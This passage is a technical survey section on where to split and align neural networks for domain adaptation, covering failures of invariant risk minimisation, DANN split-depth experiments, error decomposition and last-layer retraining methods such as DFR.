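If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the stable predictor 0.8·X₁ and the constant 0. If w₂ is not zero, the first equation gives w₁ = 0.625 and the second gives w₂ = ±0.331. The predictor 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂ relies on colour, yet it passes the scalar test for every value of β, including the value used at test time.

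The next table compares its predictions with the best ones for inputs with X₁ = 1. For X₁ = −1, all the signs flip.

| Environment | Shape and colour | Share of examples | Prediction | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 0.2 | agree | 74% | 0.956 | 0.946 |
| | differ | 26% | 0.294 | 0.385 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | agree | 70% | 0.956 | 0.929 |
| | differ | 30% | 0.294 | 0.500 |
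| Test, β = 0.9 | agree | 18% | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| | differ | 82% | 0.294 | 0.976 |

An unrestricted head could set each prediction separately. The best settings differ between the two training environments, so these features fail the full IRM condition. A head that is a single number can only raise or lower all the predictions together. In each environment, the predictions are too high when the bits agree and too low when the bits differ, and the two effects cancel exactly.

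| Predictor | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM, unrestricted heads | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, single number | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictor they list gives 0.30. The scalar version selects the colour-dependent predictor because that predictor has a lower training loss than 0.8·X₁. Adding training environments corrects the choice only if their average β lies between 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing λ here moves the IRMv1 solution away from ERM and increases its reliance on colour.

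The extra solutions exist only when shape predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original coloured MNIST, this error rate is 25%, and the scalar version finds the stable predictor, with a test loss of 0.375 against 0.985 for ERM. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, with 100 random settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM at the 25% error rate but only matched it at 10%, so the failure was milder than the exact calculation predicts.

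IRM can still fail with unrestricted heads. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors both satisfy the full condition. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM chooses the second, which is no better than always answering 0 when θ = 1/3. The exact condition is also fragile with finite data, because sampling noise makes the best heads differ slightly between environments even for a stable feature. In one test, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of three environments by at most 0.005, and the scalar version with an exact constraint then always answered 0.

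### When the extractor is too flexible

In the two-bit problem, the head is too weak to expose a bad predictor. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes a different failure, caused by the extractor. In the paper's model, each input is an invertible function of two groups of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relationship to the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on both the label and the environment.

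If everything is linear, IRM's success depends on the number of training environments. Each one adds an equation that a combination of environmental features must satisfy for its best weight to stay the same. With more environments than environmental features (d_e), no combination satisfies all the equations, barring degenerate cases, and IRM recovers the invariant predictor. With d_e or fewer environments, and linearly independent means, some combination does satisfy them. Adding it to the invariant features lowers the training risk, so IRM selects a predictor that uses it. An image model could easily have hundreds of environmental features and only a handful of training environments.

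A nonlinear extractor can fail even with more environments than that. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one in three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of the environmental features for each combination of label and training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, output the environmental features as well, and use the linear head that ERM would choose.

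When the environmental features have variance 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where the balls have radius √(ε·d_e). With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. A typical example lies about 10 units from its mean, while the radius is about 14. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to p², so it is almost zero, and on nearly all the training data the network matches the ideal invariant predictor.

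In high dimensions, however, a moderately different environment can lie almost entirely outside the balls, where the network makes the same predictions as ERM. If the environmental features' link to the label reverses strongly enough, the network's error approaches or exceeds 97.5%. A more powerful head would do little to expose the problem, because the features fail only on inputs that almost never occur in training. Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure to training environments that barely overlap, which lets an extractor memorise them. The theorem shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not how often gradient training finds one.

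Later work has not resolved IRMv1's problems. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that it does not reliably reach the intended invariance and overfits to spurious features, and proposed extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training environments. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, now says there is limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM.

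### Alignment carries forward through the layers

For domain-invariant representations, as noted earlier, exact alignment at one layer carries over to every later layer. The data-processing inequality extends this to partial alignment. If D is the distance between source and target features, then for any layers i ≤ j,

D(layer j) ≤ D(layer i).

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives the general form, which covers total variation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and many others. The proof is short for total variation, which is the largest gap between the domains in the probability of any event. An event at layer 6, such as "feature 7 is positive", corresponds to the set of layer 3 outputs that the next three layers turn into a positive feature 7. The largest gap at layer 3 is therefore taken over every event available at layer 6, and perhaps more,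 so it is at least as large as the gap at layer 6.

A single layer can remove even the largest possible difference between the source and target domains. Suppose a feature equals −1 throughout the source and 1 throughout the target. A layer that squares this feature outputs 1 in both domains, so the distance between them falls from its maximum to zero, even though the feature itself still separates them completely.

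The inequality applies to the full distance between distributions, but a linear discriminator measures only part of it. The discriminator may fail to separate the domains at layer 3 but succeed at layer 6, once the intervening layers have made a hidden difference linearly detectable. A low discriminator score at an early layer therefore does not guarantee alignment at later layers.

Enforcing invariance at a late layer also lets earlier layers keep information that later ones discard. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, often through a small projection head that practitioners remove after training. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that a nonlinear projection head can discard information itself. If training penalises outputs that change with colour, a more capable head can remove the colour information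 so that the extractor below can keep it.

### The cost of alignment when label proportions differ

The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues on the joint error of aligned features follows from the data-processing inequality. Start with the true source labels, move to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, and finally to the true target labels. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance is at most the sum of the three steps:

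d_JS(labels) ≤ √R_S(fg) + d_JS(features) + √R_T(fg).

The middle step compares predictions, which are functions of the features, so it is at most d_JS(features). Each outer step is at most the square root of an error rate. Moving d_JS(features) to the left and squaring both sides gives the bound, because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

In the earlier example, with 80% positives in the source and 20% in the target, this bound was 0.14, while simple counting gave 0.6. Zhao and Gordon used total variation to prove the tighter result in general, in work on fairness between demographic groups. If a head on aligned features predicts positives at rate r in both domains, its error is at least |r − 0.8| in the source and at least |r − 0.2| in the target, and these sum to at least 0.6 for any r. A network with no source errors must therefore misclassify at least 60% of the target.

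The same argument covers partial alignment:

R_S(fg) + R_T(fg) ≥ |difference in label shares| − d_TV(features).

In this example, if the total variation distance d_TV is 0.7 at layer 3 and 0.1 at layer 6, the bound is not useful at layer 3, but at layer 6 it implies that the joint error is at least 0.5. Moving the alignment loss to a late layer keeps more information in the early layers but doesn't remove this lower bound on the error.

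If two domains have different label proportions, a feature that always equals the label has a different distribution in each, so exact alignment rules it out. The feature still satisfies the condition of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), whatever the label proportions, because its relationship to the label is the same in both domains.

### Information that a linear head can use

Since processing cannot add information about the label, an unrestricted head would never need a late layer. A linear head often does, because it can use only part of the information in its features. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the usable information in features Z about a label Y, for a set of predictors V, as

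I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it reads Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest when it ignores Z. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z), measures how much information about Y the predictors in V can extract from Z. If V contains every predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information, which processing Z can never increase. Processing Z can increase the information available to a linear probe, which is what the difference measures when V contains only linear classifiers.

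If two independent bits are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, the bits determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no linear classifier on the two bits achieves a lower expected log loss than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0. A layer that multiplies the bits raises it to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption, where an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain version, but a language model can use only the plain one. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such increases in usable information don't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the extra step only makes existing information easier to use.

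The best layer to cut at therefore depends on the head above it. In ResNet-18, a head made of blocks 4 to 8 can compute from block 3's output everything that block 8 would have provided, but a linear probe cannot. For the probe, a later layer is better as long as the gain in usable information exceeds the loss from what the intervening layers discard. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) defines the ideal representation for a given set of heads. It contains all the label information those heads can use, and as little other information as possible that they can decode. The paper's guarantee covers new data from the training distribution, so it does not establish which layer is best under distribution shift.

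Usable information is defined for one distribution at a time, so a probe trained on the target can estimate it there. A linear probe trained on the source can still fail on the target, even when the relationship between features and labels is the same in both domains. Suppose the label is z² in both domains, and the feature z is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The best linear fit has slope 1 in the source and slope 3 in the target. At z = 2, the source fit predicts about 1.8 instead of 4. A later layer that outputs z² would solve the problem, because the best slope on that feature is 1 in both domains.

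But later layers can also combine a stable feature with a spurious one. A linear head that receives the shape bit (X₁) and the colour bit (X₂) separately can give colour a weight of zero. If a later layer outputs only 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂, no linear head can turn that score into 0.8·X₁. A nonlinear head still can, because the score always has the same sign as X₁.

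## Experiments that move the split during training

Chuang and colleagues proved bounds that allow the best split to be in the middle of a network but do not guarantee it. To find out whether it is, experimenters train a new network for each split position and compare the results.

### Moving the alignment loss

In 2019 and 2020, Chuang and colleagues moved the split in domain-adversarial training (DANN). DANN places a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and a discriminator that predicts each example's domain. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) explains that this layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and reverses the gradient in the backward pass. The same training step therefore trains the discriminator to tell the domains apart and the extractor to make their features harder to distinguish. Only layers below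 the discriminator receive the reversed gradient, so where the discriminator attaches determines which layers learn to align the domains.

The experiments covered three kinds of data, all with the same labels in source and target:

| Data | Shift | Total depth | Input to the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | Between product types, such as kitchen appliances to books | 8 | Counts of 5,000 words and word pairs |
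| Digits | MNIST to MNIST-M, which puts the digits on coloured backgrounds | 7 convolutional layers | Image |
| Digits | SVHN (photographed house numbers) to MNIST | 26 convolutional layers | Image |
| Office-31, 31 kinds of object | Between shop images, webcam photos and camera photos | 14 | Features from a pretrained ResNet-50 |

They trained each setting five times and used source validation data to decide when to stop. The weight on the alignment loss started at zero and grew during training, because a discriminator's signal is mostly noise at first.

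On all three kinds of data, the target error fell as the discriminator moved deeper, reached a minimum at an intermediate layer, and then rose. The best and worst splits differed by 19.5% on MNIST to MNIST-M and 10.4% on SVHN to MNIST, with the total number of layers unchanged.

Either the longer extractor or the shorter head could have caused the rise, so Chuang and colleagues varied them separately. With the head fixed, they added up to 6 layers to a two-layer extractor for MNIST-M and up to 24 for SVHN. The U shape appeared again, and beyond the minimum the target error rose by as much as 19.8% on MNIST-M and 8.8% on SVHN. With the extractor fixed at four layers, adding seven layers to the head lowered the error on MNIST-M by only 0.9%. They tested the head on only one pair of datasets, but the difference is large. Making the extractor wider also had less effect than making it deeper.

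Accuracy on new source digits changed far less with extractor depth, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the rise. The type of layer also mattered. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the convolutional extractor with fully connected layers, the target error on MNIST-M was higher than with no adaptation. Plots showed source and target features overlapping, but with different digits in the same place. This is the failure in the four-point example, where a flexible extractor aligned target negatives with source positives.

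These networks were small. In the Office-31 experiment, all the cuts lie above the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, so even the shallowest extractor includes a full pretrained network. The U shape still appeared, which suggests that the number of layers the alignment loss can change matters more than the total number of layers below the cut.

### Choosing a cut without target labels

Drawing these curves requires target labels, which someone using DANN would not have. Chuang and colleagues proposed estimating the target error from disagreement between models. Suppose h is the network to evaluate and P is a set of "check models". Then

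R_T(h) ≤ max over h′ in P of R_T(h, h′) + min over h′ in P of R_T(h′).

The first term, the proxy risk, is the largest disagreement between h and any check model on target inputs, and it can be computed without labels. The second term is the target error of the best check model. Measuring it requires labels, and the method assumes it is small.

P contains the networks that do well on the DANN objective, meaning that their source error plus the weighted distance between source and target features is at most some threshold ε. To estimate the proxy risk:

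1. Train a check model h′ with DANN.
2. Continue training it to disagree with h on unlabelled target data, with a heavy penalty for any increase in the DANN objective.
3. Use validation data to confirm that h′ still meets the threshold, and take the largest disagreement found as the estimate.

The method aims to judge each cut by every network that training might produce with it, not just one. For each cut, it searches for two networks, one with that cut and one check model, that disagree as much as possible on the target while both keep a low DANN objective. It then chooses the cut with the smallest maximum disagreement.

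The four-point example shows why this can work. With ε = 0.10, the linear extractor x₁ and the nonlinear extractor x₁ · x₂ both meet the threshold, but the resulting networks disagree on every target input, so the proxy risk is 1, its highest value. Allowing only linear extractors reduces it to 0, because every network that meets the threshold then makes the same target predictions. A large disagreement shows that source labels and alignment do not determine how to classify the target.

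In the experiments, the proxy risk identified the best cut accurately, and the result depended little on where the check models were cut. It also tracked the target error closely enough during training to indicate when to stop. For classifiers trained only on the source, its estimates of target error were off by an average of 0.073 for digits and 0.034 for objects, compared with 0.406 and 0.106 for estimates based on the drop in the classifiers' confidence. Check models with deeper extractors slightly overestimated the error, as expected if they have more ways to disagree.

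The estimate fails if all the check models make the same mistakes, because they then agree with one another and with a bad network. Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 disagreement method starts from the same idea, but it uses a linear critic on existing features and doesn't require the critic to align the domains.

### Aligning several layers at once

Chuang and colleagues also tested their method for avoiding the choice of a single cut. Multilayer divergence minimisation attaches a discriminator to each of a set of layers L and minimises

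R_S(h) + Σ α_i · d(p_S(g_i(x)), p_T(g_i(x))), summed over the layers i in L.

If only a late layer is aligned, the layers below it can produce that alignment in many ways. The method also aligns early layers, which limits these options without making the extractor shallower. Early layers have few ways to match the domains, and later layers then start from features that already match.

The set L contained every intermediate layer for reviews, all the added convolutional layers for MNIST-M, every fourth layer for SVHN and every second layer for Office-31. The weights α_i were either equal or decreased with depth, and the choice made little difference. Without tuning the cut, the method did about as well as the best single cut on reviews and on SVHN to MNIST, and better on MNIST to MNIST-M. It matched the best cut on most Office-31 tasks but did slightly worse when transferring from camera photos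 to shop images.

Multilayer alignment removes the choice of layer, but not the errors that alignment forces when class proportions differ between domains.

### Branching into class and domain

DANN as described so far needs unlabelled target data. Domain generalisation provides none, but its training data come from several labelled domains. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a network that splits into two branches. One predicts the object's class, and the other predicts the domain, such as photo or cartoon. An extra loss penalises the class branch when its features depend on those of the domain branch. The domain branch is not needed after training, so the final classifier has the same depth wherever the branches separate. The split depth here is the number of blocks the branches share.

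The penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each batch of images, it compares the pairwise similarities between images in one branch's features with those in the other's, and it is high when the two patterns match. Chen and colleagues used the linear version, which is zero when the two sets of features are uncorrelated, even if they depend on each other in other ways.

In DANN, the reversed gradient trains the extractor to remove information about the domain. Here the domain branch sends back an ordinary gradient, so the shared layers learn to keep that information. If the branches share almost the whole network, the class branch receives features trained to encode the domain and has few layers left to remove that information.

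Chen and colleagues also argue formally that an object's class features should stay the same when the object appears in another domain, so the layers that compute them should not depend on domain features. Taken literally, this would rule out sharing any layers. They make an exception for early blocks, which they say learn low-level features useful to both branches. The case for sharing exactly one block therefore rests on experiments.

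They tested most networks on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), training on three styles and testing on the fourth. A small convolutional network (CNN) learned to read digits at five rotation angles and was tested on a sixth. Each network has four blocks. In ResNet-18 each block is a pair of residual blocks, and in DeiT and T2T, two vision transformers, it is three attention layers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

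| Shared blocks | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT | T2T | Four-layer CNN, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No domain branch (ERM) | 79.8 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 97.9 |
| 0 (separate networks) | 80.7 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 98.0 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 96.1 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 95.9 |

Sharing one block was best or tied for best in all five networks, but its advantage over sharing none was at most 0.6 points, often within the variation between runs. Sharing all four blocks was more clearly harmful. It was 2 to 3 points worse than sharing one, and worse than ordinary training in every network.

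The averages combine very different results for different target styles. When ResNet-50 went from one shared block to four, its accuracy on sketches, the style least like the others, fell from 77.7% to 66.4%, while its accuracy on each of the other styles changed by less than half a point.

Branching also adds weights during training, which could help by itself. A ResNet-18 with the same early branches but no independence penalty reached 80.2%, between ordinary training (79.8%) and the version with the penalty (81.0%). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

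Gains were also modest on broader tests. The complete method, which also alters image styles during training, averaged 59.8% across five datasets with ResNet-18, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. DANN, which can align only the training domains in this setting, averaged 56.9%.

### A case where deeper cuts transferred better

Zama Ramirez, Tonioni and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Across Tasks and Domains*, found the opposite pattern. They wanted to label every pixel of a real street scene as road, person, building and so on (semantic segmentation), without segmentation labels for real images. They had synthetic images with labels for segmentation and for each pixel's distance from the camera, and real images with distance labels only. Their method has four steps:

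1. Train a distance network on synthetic and real images together.
2. Train a segmentation network on synthetic images.
3. Cut both networks at the same layer. Using synthetic images, train a translator network to turn the distance network's features into the segmentation network's features.
4. For a real image, run the lower part of the distance network, then the translator, then the upper part of the segmentation network.

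In their main experiment, Zama Ramirez and colleagues used synthetic images from the Synthia dataset and real ones from Cityscapes. They measured pixel accuracy and mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over classes. Applying the synthetic-trained segmentation network directly to real images gave 28.5% accuracy and an mIoU of 7.7. Placing the translator at the deepest of four cuts in a ResNet-50 gave 64.0% and 23.2.

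Accuracy and mIoU both improved on real images as the cut moved deeper through the four residual stages. On synthetic images, accuracy hardly changed and mIoU fell. The deeper cuts therefore helped specifically with the change of domain, not with segmentation in general.

Several design differences could explain the conflict with the DANN results. The most important is that the distance network had labels for real images. An extractor that confused a near object with a far one would do badly on those labels, so it could not align the domains arbitrarily. DANN has no target labels to prevent arbitrary alignment, and a deeper extractor has more ways to produce it.

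A control experiment supports this explanation. When Zama Ramirez and colleagues trained separate distance networks for synthetic and real images, mIoU on real images fell from 23.2 to 6.4, below the result without transfer. On synthetic images it fell only from 65.4 to 61.7. Deep features matched across domains when one extractor learned from both, but not when separate networks with identical architectures learned the same task on one domain each.

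The cut here also determines where the translator goes, and the translator adds its own layers at every position, whereas in the DANN experiments with fixed total depth, nothing replaces the layers that the head loses. Zama Ramirez and colleagues also did not test cuts at the end of the network. Their deepest cut comes after the last ResNet stage, but several layers above it still turn the features into a full-sized map, so their results do not rule out a decline at even deeper cuts.

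Another difference is that the two domains in this study share an extractor for the same task, whereas in the branching study the class and domain tasks share one. Training a single extractor on both domains can help transfer even if sharing it with a domain classifier hurts it.

### Telling extractor errors from head errors

Moving the cut shows that target error changes, but not which part of the network causes it. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the causes by fitting new heads to the same frozen features. They compare four error rates, shown here with invented numbers:

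| Error | Data used to fit the head | Test data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | Source (the original head) | Source | 0.02 |
| E₁ | Target | Target | 0.10 |
| E₂ | Source and target together | Target | 0.14 |
| E₃ | Source (the original head) | Target | 0.30 |

E₃ is the ordinary target error. It can be written as the sum of four parts:

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂).

- E₀, 0.02 in the example, is underfitting: the network makes errors even on the source.
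- E₁ − E₀, here 0.08, is inseparability. Even a head fitted to the target cannot tell its classes apart as well as the original head does on the source, so the extractor has failed to provide usable features.
- E₂ − E₁, here 0.04, is misalignment. The extractor arranges the classes differently in the two domains, so a single head cannot suit both as well as separate heads could.
- E₃ − E₂, here 0.16, is the head's share. A head that works better on the target exists, but training on the source did not find it.

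In the example, the extractor accounts for 0.12 of the error and the head for 0.16. Comparing target-trained and source-trained probes would give only the total difference between E₁ and E₃, so it could not separate misalignment from a badly chosen head. The overfitted DANN extractor in the four-point example fails because of misalignment, since a new head could classify the target perfectly but no single head classifies both domains correctly.

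How much of a failure is attributed to the extractor and how much to the head depends on where the network is split. Galstyan and colleagues measured everything at the last hidden layer, with linear heads. An earlier split would give the head more layers, and it might then separate classes that a linear head cannot. In that case, some of the failure attributed to the extractor would disappear or be attributed to the head instead. The calculation also requires target labels, so it can diagnose a failure but can't guide training on an unlabelled target.

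The failures differed between two datasets. The first was a version of coloured MNIST in which each digit has its own colour within a domain, but the colours change between domains. Almost every training method tested, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable but left an unseen domain easy to recognise. The digits in the unseen domain remained almost perfectly separable, yet the error on them was usually above 0.8. Misalignment and the head caused nearly all of this error. The exception was training with an HSIC penalty on domain information in the features. At the right strength, the penalty made all the domains indistinguishable, including the unseen one, and the test error fell to 0.09, the same as on the training domains.

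On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with slides from different hospitals, inseparability accounted for the largest part of the error in the better models. Early in training, the features still distinguished the hospitals, and the head caused the largest part of the error on the test hospital. Later, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, but the features also separated tumour from healthy tissue less reliably at the unseen hospitals. This happened even in ordinary training, without any loss that rewards invariance. Galstyan and colleagues note that they did not establish whether the growing invariance caused the decline.

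One experiment tested how far a better head could help by freezing a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and training only a linear classifier on the source hospitals. Its error at the test hospital was 0.077, or 0.070 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. E₂, the best possible error with these features, was estimated at 0.062, so the head added only about 0.01. A DenseNet-121 trained from scratch had an error of 0.287, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. The estimates are also imperfect, since one source-trained head had an error of 0.097 at the validation hospital, where the best possible error was estimated at 0.123.

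They also trained ResNet-18s of increasing size on coloured MNIST with the HSIC penalty. Larger networks fitted the training domains better but made the unseen domain easier to distinguish from the training domains. As in the DANN experiments, extra capacity helped the network meet its training objective but did not make its features invariant on new data.

### Transformers since 2025

Little work from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the alignment or branching layer in a transformer. Some recent object detectors align many layers at once. *TITAN* (2025) sums adversarial losses from every encoder and decoder layer, and *RT-DATR* (2025) averages an adversarial loss over encoder features at several scales. Such a loss avoids having to choose a layer, but cannot by itself show which layers benefit from alignment.

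Other systems fix the position of the split in advance. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), a study of sentiment classification, freezes the whole pretrained model and applies DANN to a small two-layer adapter on top of it. The alignment loss can then change only the adapter, however deep the pretrained model is.

The closest recent comparison of layers comes from robotics. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA, a transformer that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They found that ordinary fine-tuning damaged the visual features the model had learned in pretraining. To limit this, they added a loss that pulls the features at a chosen depth towards those of a separate, frozen vision model. They then tested the robot in simulation with new objects or instructions, new visual conditions, and changed positions.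 The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the first row averaged from their results for individual tests:

| Layers aligned | New objects or instructions | New visual conditions | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Early | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Late | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Middle layers gave the best average in every column, but only some of the differences were statistically significant. Middle layers were significantly better than early layers on new objects and visual conditions, and significantly better than late layers on new objects. The choice of layer made no significant difference for changed positions.

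Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the middle layers matter most because they combine visual and language information, while the late layers specialise in actions. On new objects and visual conditions, aligning the visual encoder, which processes the image before the transformer, also worked less well than aligning the transformer's middle layers. Freezing that encoder during fine-tuning was far worse, with success rates of 5% or less on every test.

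This loss compares two models' features for the same image, rather than matching a source distribution to a target distribution. The extractor therefore cannot satisfy it by matching one class in the source with another in the target, which is the main danger of a deep cut in DANN. The best depth here reflects where fine-tuning damages useful features, so it does not test the trade-off between alignment and extractor complexity.

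## Retraining only part of a trained network

Galstyan and colleagues traced some failures to the head and others to the extractor. Fitting a new head should restore accuracy if the features are good enough; otherwise, some lower layers have to change as well. Researchers can test which is the case by freezing some layers of a trained network and retraining the rest. In most of these experiments they freeze the extractor g and retrain the head f, though surgical fine-tuning can do the reverse.

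### Retraining the last layer

The smallest head is the final linear layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only this layer, using a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way (ERM) on the unbalanced training data.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything below it.
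3. From validation data with group labels, take all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, step 3 leaves 133 images per group, or 532 in total. The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, many more than there are images. The new head is a target-trained probe, because the balanced data used to train it doesn't contain the spurious correlation.

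Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image datasets and two text datasets. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are spuriously linked to contradiction. CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious cue. The text experiments used BERT, an early pretrained language model. All figures are percentages:

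| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR roughly matched group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. DFR lowered average accuracy somewhat, because the spurious cue helps on the majority groups.

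Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from these results that ordinary training already learns the features it needs but weights them badly. A separate test supports this. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

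The claim has limits, and the paper's own experiments show some of them. In one synthetic dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. A new linear head could recover the vehicle well from the final features when the digit's correlation with the label in training was 99%, but not when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

The benefit of retraining only the last layer also depends on the type of shift. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary images and images with altered textures. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from training the whole network on the same mixture. Accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network gave 45.7%.

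Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data. They found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) offers one explanation. The final average over the image grid mixes bird and background features, so the last layer receives some features that carry both and has to keep or suppress them together. The paper proposes replacing the average with an attention step that learns how much weight to give each location, and retraining this step along with the last layer. The retrained part then begins just before the averaging, where bird and background still occupy different places. Uselis and Oh's intermediate layer classifiers begin at an earlier layer but keep the head linear.

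### How much the balanced data matters

DFR needs group labels, which are often expensive or unavailable. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how far last-layer retraining gets without them. One option is to balance only the classes, for example equal numbers of blond and non-blond people whatever their gender. Another, selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training. It picks the held-out examples on which the two disagree most, requests class labels for those, and adjusts the existing last layer. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

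| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, class-balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Last layer, group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The CivilComments figures here use four groups instead of sixteen, so they are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. SELF performed nearly as well as DFR using class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, although it still used a small group-labelled set to choose its settings.

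LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch" from training a network on 95% of the training data and refitting its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Compared with training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, though it lowered it on MultiNLI. The gain was puzzling because both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first tested whether the method works because of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink to a single point late in training. The features did not collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. They had suspected that if majority examples determined that point, the original head would misclassify minority examples, and new data with uncollapsed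 features might correct it.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the retraining data, keeping the total amount constant. Retraining the last layer helped only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. When the two were equally balanced, it gave no significant gain. They attribute much of the earlier improvement to a weak baseline, because the 2023 class-balancing method harms whole-network training on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the standard retraining data came from a validation set with better group balance than the training set.

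This removes most of the free gain but leaves the case for retraining only the last layer largely intact. At a given group ratio, retraining only the last layer gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network. Under these spurious correlations, changing the data mattered far more than retraining more layers. The experiments used the same ResNet-50 and BERT models as the original work, so it is unclear whether these results hold for newer pretrained models.

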